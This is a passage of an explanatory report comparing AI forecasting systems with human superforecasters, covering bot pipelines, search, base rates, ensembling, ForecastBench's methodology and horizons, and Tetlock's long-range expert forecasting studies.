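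Next, several models forecast separately. Cassi used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, and had another model analyze their reasoning and produce the final forecast. If one model forecasts 30% because it counts a confidential draft and the other forecasts 5% because it doesn't, the final model can check the rules instead of averaging the two forecasts.

When a question comes from a prediction platform, Cassi's program also compares its forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a model can revise the forecast. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on the same benchmark clearly beat the prices it was given.

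FutureSearch built a system for the prediction market Kalshi that has a separate step for base rates, which Cassi's description does not include. Six agents research each question. One looks for base rates, and the others cover the current situation, the key factors, expert opinion, the case for Yes and the case for No. The system then takes the median of three forecasts. FutureSearch says this costs about $0.60 a question, which makes it affordable to run again whenever news arrives.

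A short pipeline can also produce a good score. xAI's entry gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, a few search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. In January it was level with Cassi on ForecastBench. By July, Cassi had taken first place after improving how its agent gathers and organizes information, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

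### Finding what is already known

The largest measured gain comes from search. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which an agent searches the news itself. On live prediction-market questions, the system's Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, according to *Automated Oracle*, a review of forecasting agents. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 40% on every question would score about 0.36, and one who gave it 68% would score about 0.10.

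The company ran that test itself, on only 64 markets, and a search can find a market's price as well as the news. In an older system by Halawi and colleagues, removing search worsened the Brier score by only 0.020. The benefit of search presumably depends on how much has happened since the model's training ended.

Splitting a question before searching seems to help a little. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarizes research in which this step improved the Brier score on 1,499 automatically written questions from 0.141 to 0.132.

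The choice of search service seems to matter less. In spring, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all forecast with DeepSeek-R1 but searched in different ways. The best used Perplexity and averaged 3.47 points per question, and the runner-up used AskNews and averaged 3.23. Over three seasons, no service was consistently ahead. A bot that did no research scored lower than the AskNews bot in spring, but their confidence intervals overlapped, so the spring test is much weaker evidence for search than Bridgewater's.

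Using several search services at once may be more useful. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot contest, combines AskNews, Perplexity and GPT-5's web search with a tool that screenshots the web pages that will settle the question. Metaculus repeats this description from the bot's maker but doesn't claim that any part of it explains the win.

Bots can also read sources that few people would open. De Neufville says that for one Cup question, Preseen's agent interpreted Ethiopian election results from Amharic PDFs on the election board's website. Like the Vatican newsletters, this is an anecdote from someone who works with the company, and he doesn't say how many points it earned. But if a document like that justifies a forecast of 95% while everyone else is at 70%, the forecast earns about 20 points on average.

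Language models work fast enough to make this kind of reading practical. De Neufville estimates that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour, about eighty times as fast if the week has forty working hours. The bots still miss some information because some web pages that people can read don't load properly for them.

Fast research is most valuable when part of the answer already exists. For the question about the average US gasoline price in April 2026, a bot can look up two-thirds of the daily prices twenty days into the month. If the price over the last ten days is then 30 cents higher than expected, the monthly average will be only 10 cents higher than expected. No daily prices for April 2028 exist yet, so a bot forecasting that month's average can't look any up.

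### Base rates and deadlines

People often rely on judgment because counting past cases would take too long. De Neufville argues that bots can instead base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies.

ForecastBench gives some support for this. Half of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute considers language models especially well suited to these questions because answering them involves looking up data and establishing base rates. AI systems matched superforecasters on them in May 2026, about two months before an AI system first ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

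Forecasters can gain a lot from a single base rate. Mantic gives an example in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published in March 2026. In the bot contest of early 2025, only 18.8% of the questions asking whether something would happen before a certain date resolved Yes. Mantic then scored 18.8% as the forecast for every such question in the next contest. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, this forecast scored 22.3 without using any articles. That was about half the score of the best general models, which scored about 45.

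Such questions usually resolve No partly because many events depend on several steps all happening on time. If an event requires four steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening on time, the chance of meeting the deadline is only 0.8⁴, or 41%.

The best models seem to be good at predicting when something won't happen by a deadline. FutureSearch tested nine AI agents on 2,386 past questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score of any single agent, 0.120 on a Brier-type scale. Most of its largest wins over the others were correct "no" forecasts on questions with deadlines. However, the benchmark is FutureSearch's own and compares AI models only with one another. The spring bot team trailed the Pros on yes-or-no questions, so it isn't clear that bots are better than skilled people at forecasting "no".

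Bots can also badly misinterpret deadline questions. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one maker reports losing 90 points because the bot didn't assume that the event had not happened yet. Another maker's worst result, almost twice as bad as the next worst, came from a bot that didn't interpret "before" a date as between now and that date.

An error in a base rate changes a forecast less over a short period. Suppose a kind of event has happened once every four years on average, at random times. The chance of one in the next two months is about 4%, and the chance of one in the next five years is about 71%. If the real rate has doubled, the correct figures are about 8% and 92%, so the two-month forecast is off by about 4 percentage points and the five-year forecast by about 20.

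### Combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors, but only the errors that they don't share. Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, averaging zero, and any two forecasts' errors have a correlation of r. The average of the forecasts keeps this share of the original squared error:

share remaining = r + (1 − r)/n

When the correlation between forecasts' errors is 0.8, averaging five forecasts leaves 84% of a single forecast's squared error, and averaging fifty leaves just over 80%. When the correlation is 0.4, averaging five leaves 52%. Adding a different kind of model can therefore help more than running the same one many times.

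Mantic found that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so combining them gained little. The best set of five forecasts had two from a model Mantic had trained itself and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace because it was accurate and made different errors from the others. Mantic seems to have chosen this set by its score on the test questions, so the set would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

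Combining several agents' forecasts can be only slightly more accurate than using the best single model. In FutureSearch's test, the combination scored 0.116 and Claude Opus 5 alone scored 0.120 (lower is better), a statistically significant difference.

Some makers also adjust the final probability. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies that by a number b, adds a constant and converts the result back. If the constant is zero, a forecast of 80% becomes 89% when b is 1.5 and 67% when b is 0.5. Makers have to set b and the constant using past results, because overconfident models need a b below 1 and underconfident ones need a b above 1.

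*AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025. Bridgewater's system also uses Platt scaling, but Cassi doesn't because it found that current models are already well calibrated.

Combining forecasts should work best on questions that resolve soon, because many of the errors there are slips that differ from run to run, such as a missed article or a misread rule. Averaging can't correct an error that all the models share, such as a wrong assumption about how the world will develop.

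### Updating when nothing happens

A bot that runs every morning gains points even on days without news. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within sixty days and is equally likely to happen at any moment until it does. If it hasn't happened with d days left, its chance is:

chance = 1 − 0.7^(d/60)

The probability falls to 16% with thirty days left and 6% with ten. Someone who stays at 30% the whole time scores about 6.5 points less, on average, than a bot that lowers its forecast to match. Over twenty such questions, the loss is about 130 points, slightly more than the gap between first and fifth place in the Cup on 20 August. A careful person who revises every week or two would lose far less.

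Updating forecasts every day is cheap for a bot. At FutureSearch's $0.60 a run, daily updates on fifty questions that each stay open for sixty days would cost $1,800 for the season.

Daily updates help most near the deadline. In the example, when ten days are left, a day without the event lowers the chance by about half a percentage point. If the same 30% chance were spread over two years, the first day without the event would lower it by only 0.03 points.

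### Training a model on past questions

Most bots use general models without specific training in forecasting. Mantic tested what such training adds to gpt-oss-120b, a relatively small OpenAI model. The test used about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" from August 2024 to December 2025, a period after the model's knowledge ended.

Mantic's research agents collected information on each question and summarized it for the model. The model then forecast each question eight times. Training rewarded each forecast according to its Brier score and strengthened the reasoning behind the forecasts that did better than the others.

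The model described different ways the event might come about, each with a weight and a spread of likely dates, instead of stating a probability directly. For the S-1 question, it might give 20% weight to the company being in a hurry, with a 50% chance of filing by the deadline, and 80% weight to the company waiting for a better market, with a 2% chance. The forecast would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12%.

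Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, on unseen questions from the spring 2025 bot contest. A version trained without Mantic's research and tools gained only 3 points and never reached 38.6. The research and tools must therefore have been worth more than 3 points before any training, and they also made the training more effective.

Mantic ran this test itself, but academic work has found similar results. Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a much smaller model on prediction-market questions and news headlines until it matched or beat OpenAI's o1. Both methods need questions with known answers, which favors questions that resolve quickly.

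In November, Thinking Machines published Mantic's next version, the agent that made the S&P 500 forecasts. Mantic trained it with "point-in-time" research tools, which return only what was available on the forecast date. This lets a model practice on past questions without looking up the answers, provided the date limits work.

Training doesn't explain Mantic's early success in the Cup, because in 2025 it competed with general models and its own research system.

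### What helps and what makers believe helps

Metaculus can test how some features of a bot affect its score because it runs many bots that differ in only one respect. In spring it ran eight models in two versions, one standard and one that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version scored higher for all eight models, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the pairs were independent. GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points.

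Improving the prompt helps less reliably. Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* found that automatically improved prompts clearly helped the small model GPT-4.1-nano, helped GPT-4.1 somewhat, and didn't help DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1's gain did not carry over to a live contest in autumn 2025, where the bot with the improved prompt averaged 2.8 points and the bot with the ordinary prompt averaged 4.7. Metaculus had tuned the prompt to match the Community Prediction, not actual outcomes.

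For most other ingredients, the main evidence is Metaculus' survey of bot makers. The table compares the correlations between bots' features and their scores in two seasons, using *AI Forecasting in 2026* for autumn and Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* for spring:

| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Explicit base rates | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
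| Limits on extreme forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| More hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The results were inconsistent between the two surveys, though the surveys also used somewhat different scores and groups of bots. Explicit base rates and limits on extreme forecasts looked like two of the best ideas in autumn but made no visible difference in spring. Base rates may still be useful, since bot makers may compute them badly, and a good model may use them without a special step.

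The spring survey tested 33 features on about 42 bots. Four features passed the usual 5% threshold, where one or two would be expected to pass by luck. None passed after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. To pass the corrected test on its own, a feature would have needed a correlation of about 0.47. The highest was 0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Weak bots are underrepresented because only prize winners had to answer the survey.

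These figures offer little support for some popular advice. One bot maker called debate between models "powerful", but bots whose models criticized their own forecasts did no better than the rest. The same maker blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which seemed overconfident, but bots using that model did slightly better than average. Combining several forecasts correlated slightly negatively with score (−0.19), although direct tests provide better evidence in its favor.

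More evidence supports makers' belief in research. Reading full web pages (+0.33) and researching sub-questions (+0.24) both correlated positively with score, and makers who concentrated on research tended to do better than those who concentrated on reasoning. None of these results is conclusive alone, but they agree with Bridgewater's and Mantic's tests.

Many makers also told Metaculus that simple bots work better. One bot came 20th in autumn with two search services and three forecasts per question, then fell to about 63rd after its maker added several features. The maker hadn't tested the additions separately, but thought that one of them, a rule against forecasting when research was thin, had probably made the bot skip questions.

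## Do people still beat AI when the question lies further ahead?

There is no good evidence on whether people still beat today's AI systems on long-range questions. The only scores that compare people and AI by forecast horizon are for superforecasters and a 2024 model. Those scores stop at 180 days, and the human lead doesn't grow steadily as the horizon lengthens. Newer systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but mainly on questions that resolved within a few weeks.

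### How ForecastBench asks about the distant future

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a new round of ForecastBench every two weeks. Each round now has 250 automatically generated questions, called dataset questions, and 250 market questions from Metaculus and three other forecasting platforms.

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, set eight dates for every dataset question: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after the forecasts are due, and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years after. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the same eight horizons and writes the task as estimating a probability:

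P(Y(f + h) > v, given the data up to f)

Here f is the forecast date, h is the horizon, Y is the series and v is its value on the forecast date. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from September 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* One question was whether an official estimate of US inflation over the next thirty years would be higher a year later. Another was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later.

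A market question needs only one forecast, and its horizon depends on its deadline. In the same round, one concerned casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan up to 30 September, two days away, and another concerned whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

A dataset question doesn't always get harder as its date moves further away. Suppose a share index grows by an average of 7% a year, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If growth is normally distributed and independent between periods, the chance that the index will be above its present level is about 52% after a week, 67% after a year and 92% after ten years. A forecaster who knows only the trend will do much better at ten years than at a week. Success on such questions may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting wars or elections ten years ahead.

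### The longest horizon with results

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts ForecastBench's longest questions at ten years, while Eclibra's article puts them at one year. The questions do extend to ten years, but there are no results from people beyond one year. The superforecasters gave their forecasts on 21 July 2024, so their one-year forecasts came due in July 2025 and their three-year forecasts come due in July 2027.

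The number of resolved forecasts confirms that the one-year results are in. Of the 200 questions in the superforecasters' set, 90 were market questions and 110 were dataset questions, so the four horizons up to 180 days could supply at most 440 resolved dataset forecasts. According to Dominus, 521 had resolved by August 2026, so at least 81 must have been one-year forecasts.

The one-year forecasts just meet this report's definition of long-range, but they have little influence on the ranking. They make up at most 110 of the 521 dataset forecasts, and dataset questions determine half the overall score, so the one-year forecasts account for no more than about 11% of the superforecasters' result.

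The market questions may eventually test long-range forecasting better. Only 57 of the 90 had resolved by August 2026, so up to 33 may still have been open more than two years after the superforecasters answered them.

### People against a 2024 model

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 random questions from the set of 200. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and the researchers used the median as the superforecasters' answer. They also surveyed 500 members of the public and tested 17 language models.

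The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had seen the current market forecasts. Karger and colleagues also separated the two sets of scores by horizon:

| Horizon | Forecasts | Superforecasters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 106 | 0.076 | 0.093 | 0.017 |
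| 30 days | 112 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.042 |
| 90 days | 110 | 0.172 | 0.151 | −0.021 |
| 180 days | 169 | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.028 |

People's lead over AI more than doubles between 7 and 30 days, turns into a deficit at 90 days and returns at 180. The table therefore doesn't show an advantage that grows steadily as questions get more distant. A difference in subject matter can't explain the reversal between 30 and 90 days, because the questions at both ranges were almost all about the same series.

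Chance is a more likely explanation, because the forecasts at each horizon were not independent. For example, a fall in share prices just before the 90-day date would have changed the answers to many questions at once, and a forecaster who happened to expect lower prices would have scored better on all of them. The 110 forecasts at that horizon therefore contain much less information than 110 independent ones would.

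The 180-day scores also cover a different mix of questions. There were only 110 dataset questions, so at least 59 of the 169 forecasts were on market questions. The superforecasters found those easier, averaging 0.074 on them and 0.118 on dataset questions, which helps explain why their score improved so much between 90 and 180 days.

Some of the market questions probably had no outcome yet either, because Karger and colleagues scored 76 but only 57 had resolved by August 2026. For unresolved questions, they measured how far each forecast was from the crowd's latest forecast, so a forecast that matched the crowd's counted as right.

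People probably led on dataset questions at 180 days too. Their average lead on market questions was 0.033. If that held for the market questions in the 180-day group, their lead on the dataset questions in that group was about 0.025. This is slightly more than their average lead of 0.020 on dataset questions across all four horizons, but the model they beat is now more than two years old.

### Likely parity in July 2026

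In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters with a score of 0.101 to their 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend in the best models' scores and predicted parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that models had likely reached parity, about four months before the central estimate.

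The announcement was based on tests of whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these differences is statistically significant, but results like xAI's and DeepMind's could also occur if people had a small real lead.

ForecastBench now reports accuracy on a scale called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

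Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and always answering 50% scores 50. When the institute introduced it in March 2026, superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), last revised in mid-September, gives the latest published scores: 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for the public. In Brier scores, superforecasters lead the best AI systems by only about 0.0006.

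The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August even though they made no new forecasts, because ForecastBench rescales old scores as its pool of questions changes. Only the gap between two forecasters on the same day is meaningful. On these questions, the best AI system was 4.5 points behind the superforecasters in April, and Cassi was 1.0 point ahead of them in August.

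That lead could easily be due to chance. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, so that forecasters aren't penalized for facing harder questions. In Dominus' calculation, the superforecasters' squared error was 0.0173 lower than the market's and Cassi's was 0.0220 lower. Cassi therefore led by 0.0047, but the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012.

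The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so both comparisons depend on this kind of adjustment. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench links the two sides through other models. Suppose an older model trailed the superforecasters by 0.04 on the 2024 questions, and a new system beats that model by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The new system then appears to be 0.01 behind the superforecasters. That estimate is right only if the older model would also have trailed the superforecasters by 0.04 on the 2026 questions.

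### What a system has proved after 50 days

ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after submission, because the institute found that it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. By then, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due, along with any market questions that resolved early. A system can therefore match the superforecasters without any resolved forecasts at a horizon of two months.

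Cassi's entry of 10 May 2026 shows how far behind the long horizons are:

| Horizon | Superforecasters' results due | Cassi's results due |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 28 July 2024 | 17 May 2026 |
| 30 days | 20 August 2024 | 9 June 2026 |
| 90 days | 19 October 2024 | 8 August 2026 |
| 180 days | 17 January 2025 | 6 November 2026 |
| 1 year | 21 July 2025 | 10 May 2027 |
| 3 years | 21 July 2027 | 9 May 2029 |
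| 5 years | 20 July 2029 | 9 May 2031 |
| 10 years | 19 July 2034 | 7 May 2036 |

Cassi first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, 50 days after that entry. When the institute announced likely parity on 16 July, the entry's longest resolved dataset forecasts had a horizon of 30 days, and its market forecasts had a horizon of at most 67 days.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* says entrants will get their first resolved forecasts after 14 days, and the July announcement says systems typically join the preliminary ranking after about 10. That ranking uses only dataset questions, so a new entrant's place depends entirely on 7-day forecasts. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking.

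Waiting longer helps less than one might expect, because new rounds keep adding short-range results. If a system enters every round for a year and answers the same number of dataset questions each time, 59% of its resolved forecasts at the end of the year will have horizons of 30 days or less, and about 1% will have a one-year horizon.

This matters if AI systems and people are good at different horizons. For example, a system that beat superforecasters by 0.02 at 7 and 30 days but trailed them by 0.02 at 90 days, 180 days and one year would enter the ranking 0.02 ahead on dataset questions. Once its first round had resolved at all five horizons, it would be 0.004 behind on that round.

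In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking, but by mid-April three had fallen below them. Good Judgment attributes the early lead to noise in a small sample. The drop would also be consistent with the models being weaker at longer horizons, since later results include longer-range forecasts. But systems that lead early have often been lucky, so on average they fall back even if the horizon makes no difference.

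### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the institute's announcement, objects to the age of the human forecasts, the conditions under which people made them, and the questions.

The company compares the contest to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. The institute concedes much of this and warns that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. People's skill may not have changed much since then, so an old score isn't necessarily unfair to them. The larger problem is that each new AI system is further removed from the questions that the people answered.

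Good Judgment, whose research found that teams beat individuals, also says the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. But the superforecasters did not form lasting teams, and the company says even its smallest projects use at least 16 people per question, twice ForecastBench's average.

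Doubling the number of people would probably make only a modest difference. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, increasing the group from eight forecasters to sixteen would reduce the squared error of their average by about 8%. Longer discussion might help more. Allowing updates could help either side. The AI systems also give one forecast per question in each round, and they could revise far more often than people.

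The objection to the questions matters most for long-range claims. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are scarce. ForecastBench's market questions are supposed to be closer to these, but the company points out that they include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, both of which databases can settle. Even a fair ForecastBench result at five years might not apply to the subjects on which people claim an advantage over AI.

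Data-heavy questions haven't always favored AI, though. In the 2024 round, the superforecasters' largest lead was in economics and business, where they scored 0.134 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.224 (lower is better). They trailed only on the environment and energy, by a small margin.

Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the parity announcement. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes their reasons, including the worry that one of many AI systems would eventually pass the baseline by luck. If ten systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, but each had an independent 10% chance of ranking above them, at least one would do so 65% of the time.

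Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying market prices, though the superforecasters saw those prices too.

When *Not So Fast* appeared, the institute had already announced revised dataset questions and a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It doesn't seem to have published results by early December, and Alexander was still citing the July announcement on 19 November. A new round would give current systems and people the same questions, but it couldn't settle the long-range issue quickly, because forecasts collected in autumn 2026 won't reach the one-year horizon until autumn 2027 and the three-year horizon until 2029.

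### Comparisons outside the main ranking

Alur and colleagues tested a newer AI system, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, on the superforecasters' original questions. They used the same 498 forecasts that Karger and colleagues had scored, at horizons of up to 180 days, and found its accuracy indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists Brier scores of 0.108 for the AI and 0.111 for the superforecasters, apparently from this test.

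Using the same questions removes the need to adjust for difficulty. But the company ran the test after the outcomes were known, so a web search could have given the system information the people did not have. The survey does not regard tests like this as conclusive and calls for the systems to compete on live questions.

People may also beat AI on short-range questions in some subjects, contrary to the reported split. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, while Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but a forecast of 90% would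 also have scored well, with a squared error of only 0.01.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has collected forecasts that may eventually allow a more direct comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and labels each with its horizon. The experts are specialists in the subject, not people chosen for their forecasting records. Bright Line Watch shows their median forecasts and a version corrected for pessimism.

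The forecasters had different information because they made their forecasts at different times. Mantic forecast on 16 June, Preseen on 8 and 21 July, and FutureSearch between 7 and 27 July. The experts had until 27 July, and the Metaculus probabilities date from 11 August, so the Metaculus community could use eight more weeks of news than Mantic. A fair comparison would have to allow for these differences, particularly on questions with near deadlines.

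Bright Line Watch checked on 19 August which questions had resolved or been annulled, but it hasn't scored the forecasters against one another, so there is no winner to report at any horizon. The experts answered only six of the events, too few to separate forecasters of similar skill. If scores varied as much from question to question as in Metaculus' spring bot contest, a gap would have to be at least about 21 points per question to show up reliably across six questions. The Pros' largest lead in any of the bot contests was about 20.

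| Comparison | Horizon | Number of questions or forecasts | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 7 days | 106 | People |
| Superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 30 days | 112 | People |
| Superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 90 days | 110 | AI |
| Superforecasters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 180 days | 169 | People |
| Superforecasters and AIA Forecaster, on past questions | 7 to 180 days | 498 | AI, by a negligible margin |
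| Superforecasters of 2024 and Cassi, July 2026 | People up to 1 year or more; Cassi up to 67 days | 578 for people; different questions for Cassi | Level |
| Metaculus Pros and bots, spring and summer 2026 | Up to about 4 months | 99 in spring | People, but not significantly |
| Bright Line Watch's experts and three AI systems, 2026 | Varies | 6 shared events | No scores yet |
| ForecastBench's 3-, 5- and 10-year dataset forecasts | 3 to 10 years | None resolved | Unknown until at least July 2027 |

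## How accurate are the best human forecasters over several years?

Skilled people can forecast some political changes well even 25 years ahead. On other subjects, their 25-year forecasts are only slightly more accurate than a simple rule, and they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Evidence about superforecasters rarely covers forecasts more than one year ahead, and almost never more than three.

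### Expert Political Judgment

Philip Tetlock started collecting forecasts from political and economic experts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave probabilities for outcomes in about sixty countries, both inside and outside their own fields. Questions usually had three possible answers, such as whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Many questions had a short-range and a long-range version, for example about the next election and the one after it, so Tetlock could compare accuracy at different ranges on the same subject.

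Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review, Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the book's scores for both horizons. In plainer units, they are roughly:

| | 1–2 years ahead | Mostly 3–5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | 15 points | 16 points |
| Experts: share of the variation in outcomes they predicted | 16% | 13% |
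| Non-experts: typical gap | 15 points | 14 points |
| Non-experts: share of the variation predicted | 14% | 13% |

The experts weren't very accurate even one or two years ahead, and they were only a little less accurate three to five years ahead. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which Muehlhauser had taken to mean a larger drop.

The experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* struggled to beat people from other fields, and they had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and the economy. Many people remember the book as proof that experts are no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, a reading that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Harford's description of the specialists as "barely more predictive" than the chimps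 is closer to what the book found.

### Superforecasters and their short questions

Tetlock's next research program, the Good Judgment Project, entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Most superforecasters come from the project. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they had to be in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament. Their advantage persisted from year to year, but they showed it mainly on short-range questions, since most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead.

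About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance on a measure of whether they leaned the right way. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer horizons. But the 375-day and 125-day results cover different sets of questions, because only the few questions that stayed open for more than a year could have a forecast at 375 days.

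### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked some experts to forecast much further ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each group considered 21 countries. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes.

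By 2022, three of the countries had become declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. By then, the answer to nine of the 40 border questions was yes. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) of subject specialists and the other forecasters. It also gives the score of a rule that always forecasts the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

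| Subject | Horizon | Frequency of change | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

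Scores get worse at longer ranges partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. On borders, even the base-rate rule's score worsened from 0.09 to 0.17. A better measure of skill is how much lower the forecasters' error was than the rule's. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was about two-thirds lower at ten years and half lower at 25. On borders, it was about a third lower at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

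Another measure is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that nuclear experts scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while non-experts fell from 93% to 89%. On questions about borders, both groups fell from 86% to 75%.

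The nuclear experts gave the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons an average chance of 71% to 75% over 25 years, compared with 51% to 54% from the other forecasters. They also gave lower probabilities than the others did to most of the countries that didn't acquire them. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

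The result is less secure than its p-values suggest. Tetlock and colleagues tested the experts' lead on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but many of these overlap. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests settled five of them. All the nuclear successes come from three countries, and Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance". But the experts still led when the team counted only the hard cases.

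One different event could also have reversed part of the ranking. In 1997, nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and non-experts put it at 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but a single outcome can't show which group was closer to the real risk. If someone had used one, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 to the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better).

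Even good forecasters tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people whose first forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. They may have expected the risk to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues think they were more likely anchored to that first forecast.

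These people were not superforecasters, and they spent only about a minute on each country. A carefully selected team with more time might do better, particularly since averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years.

### Why distant questions can score better than near ones

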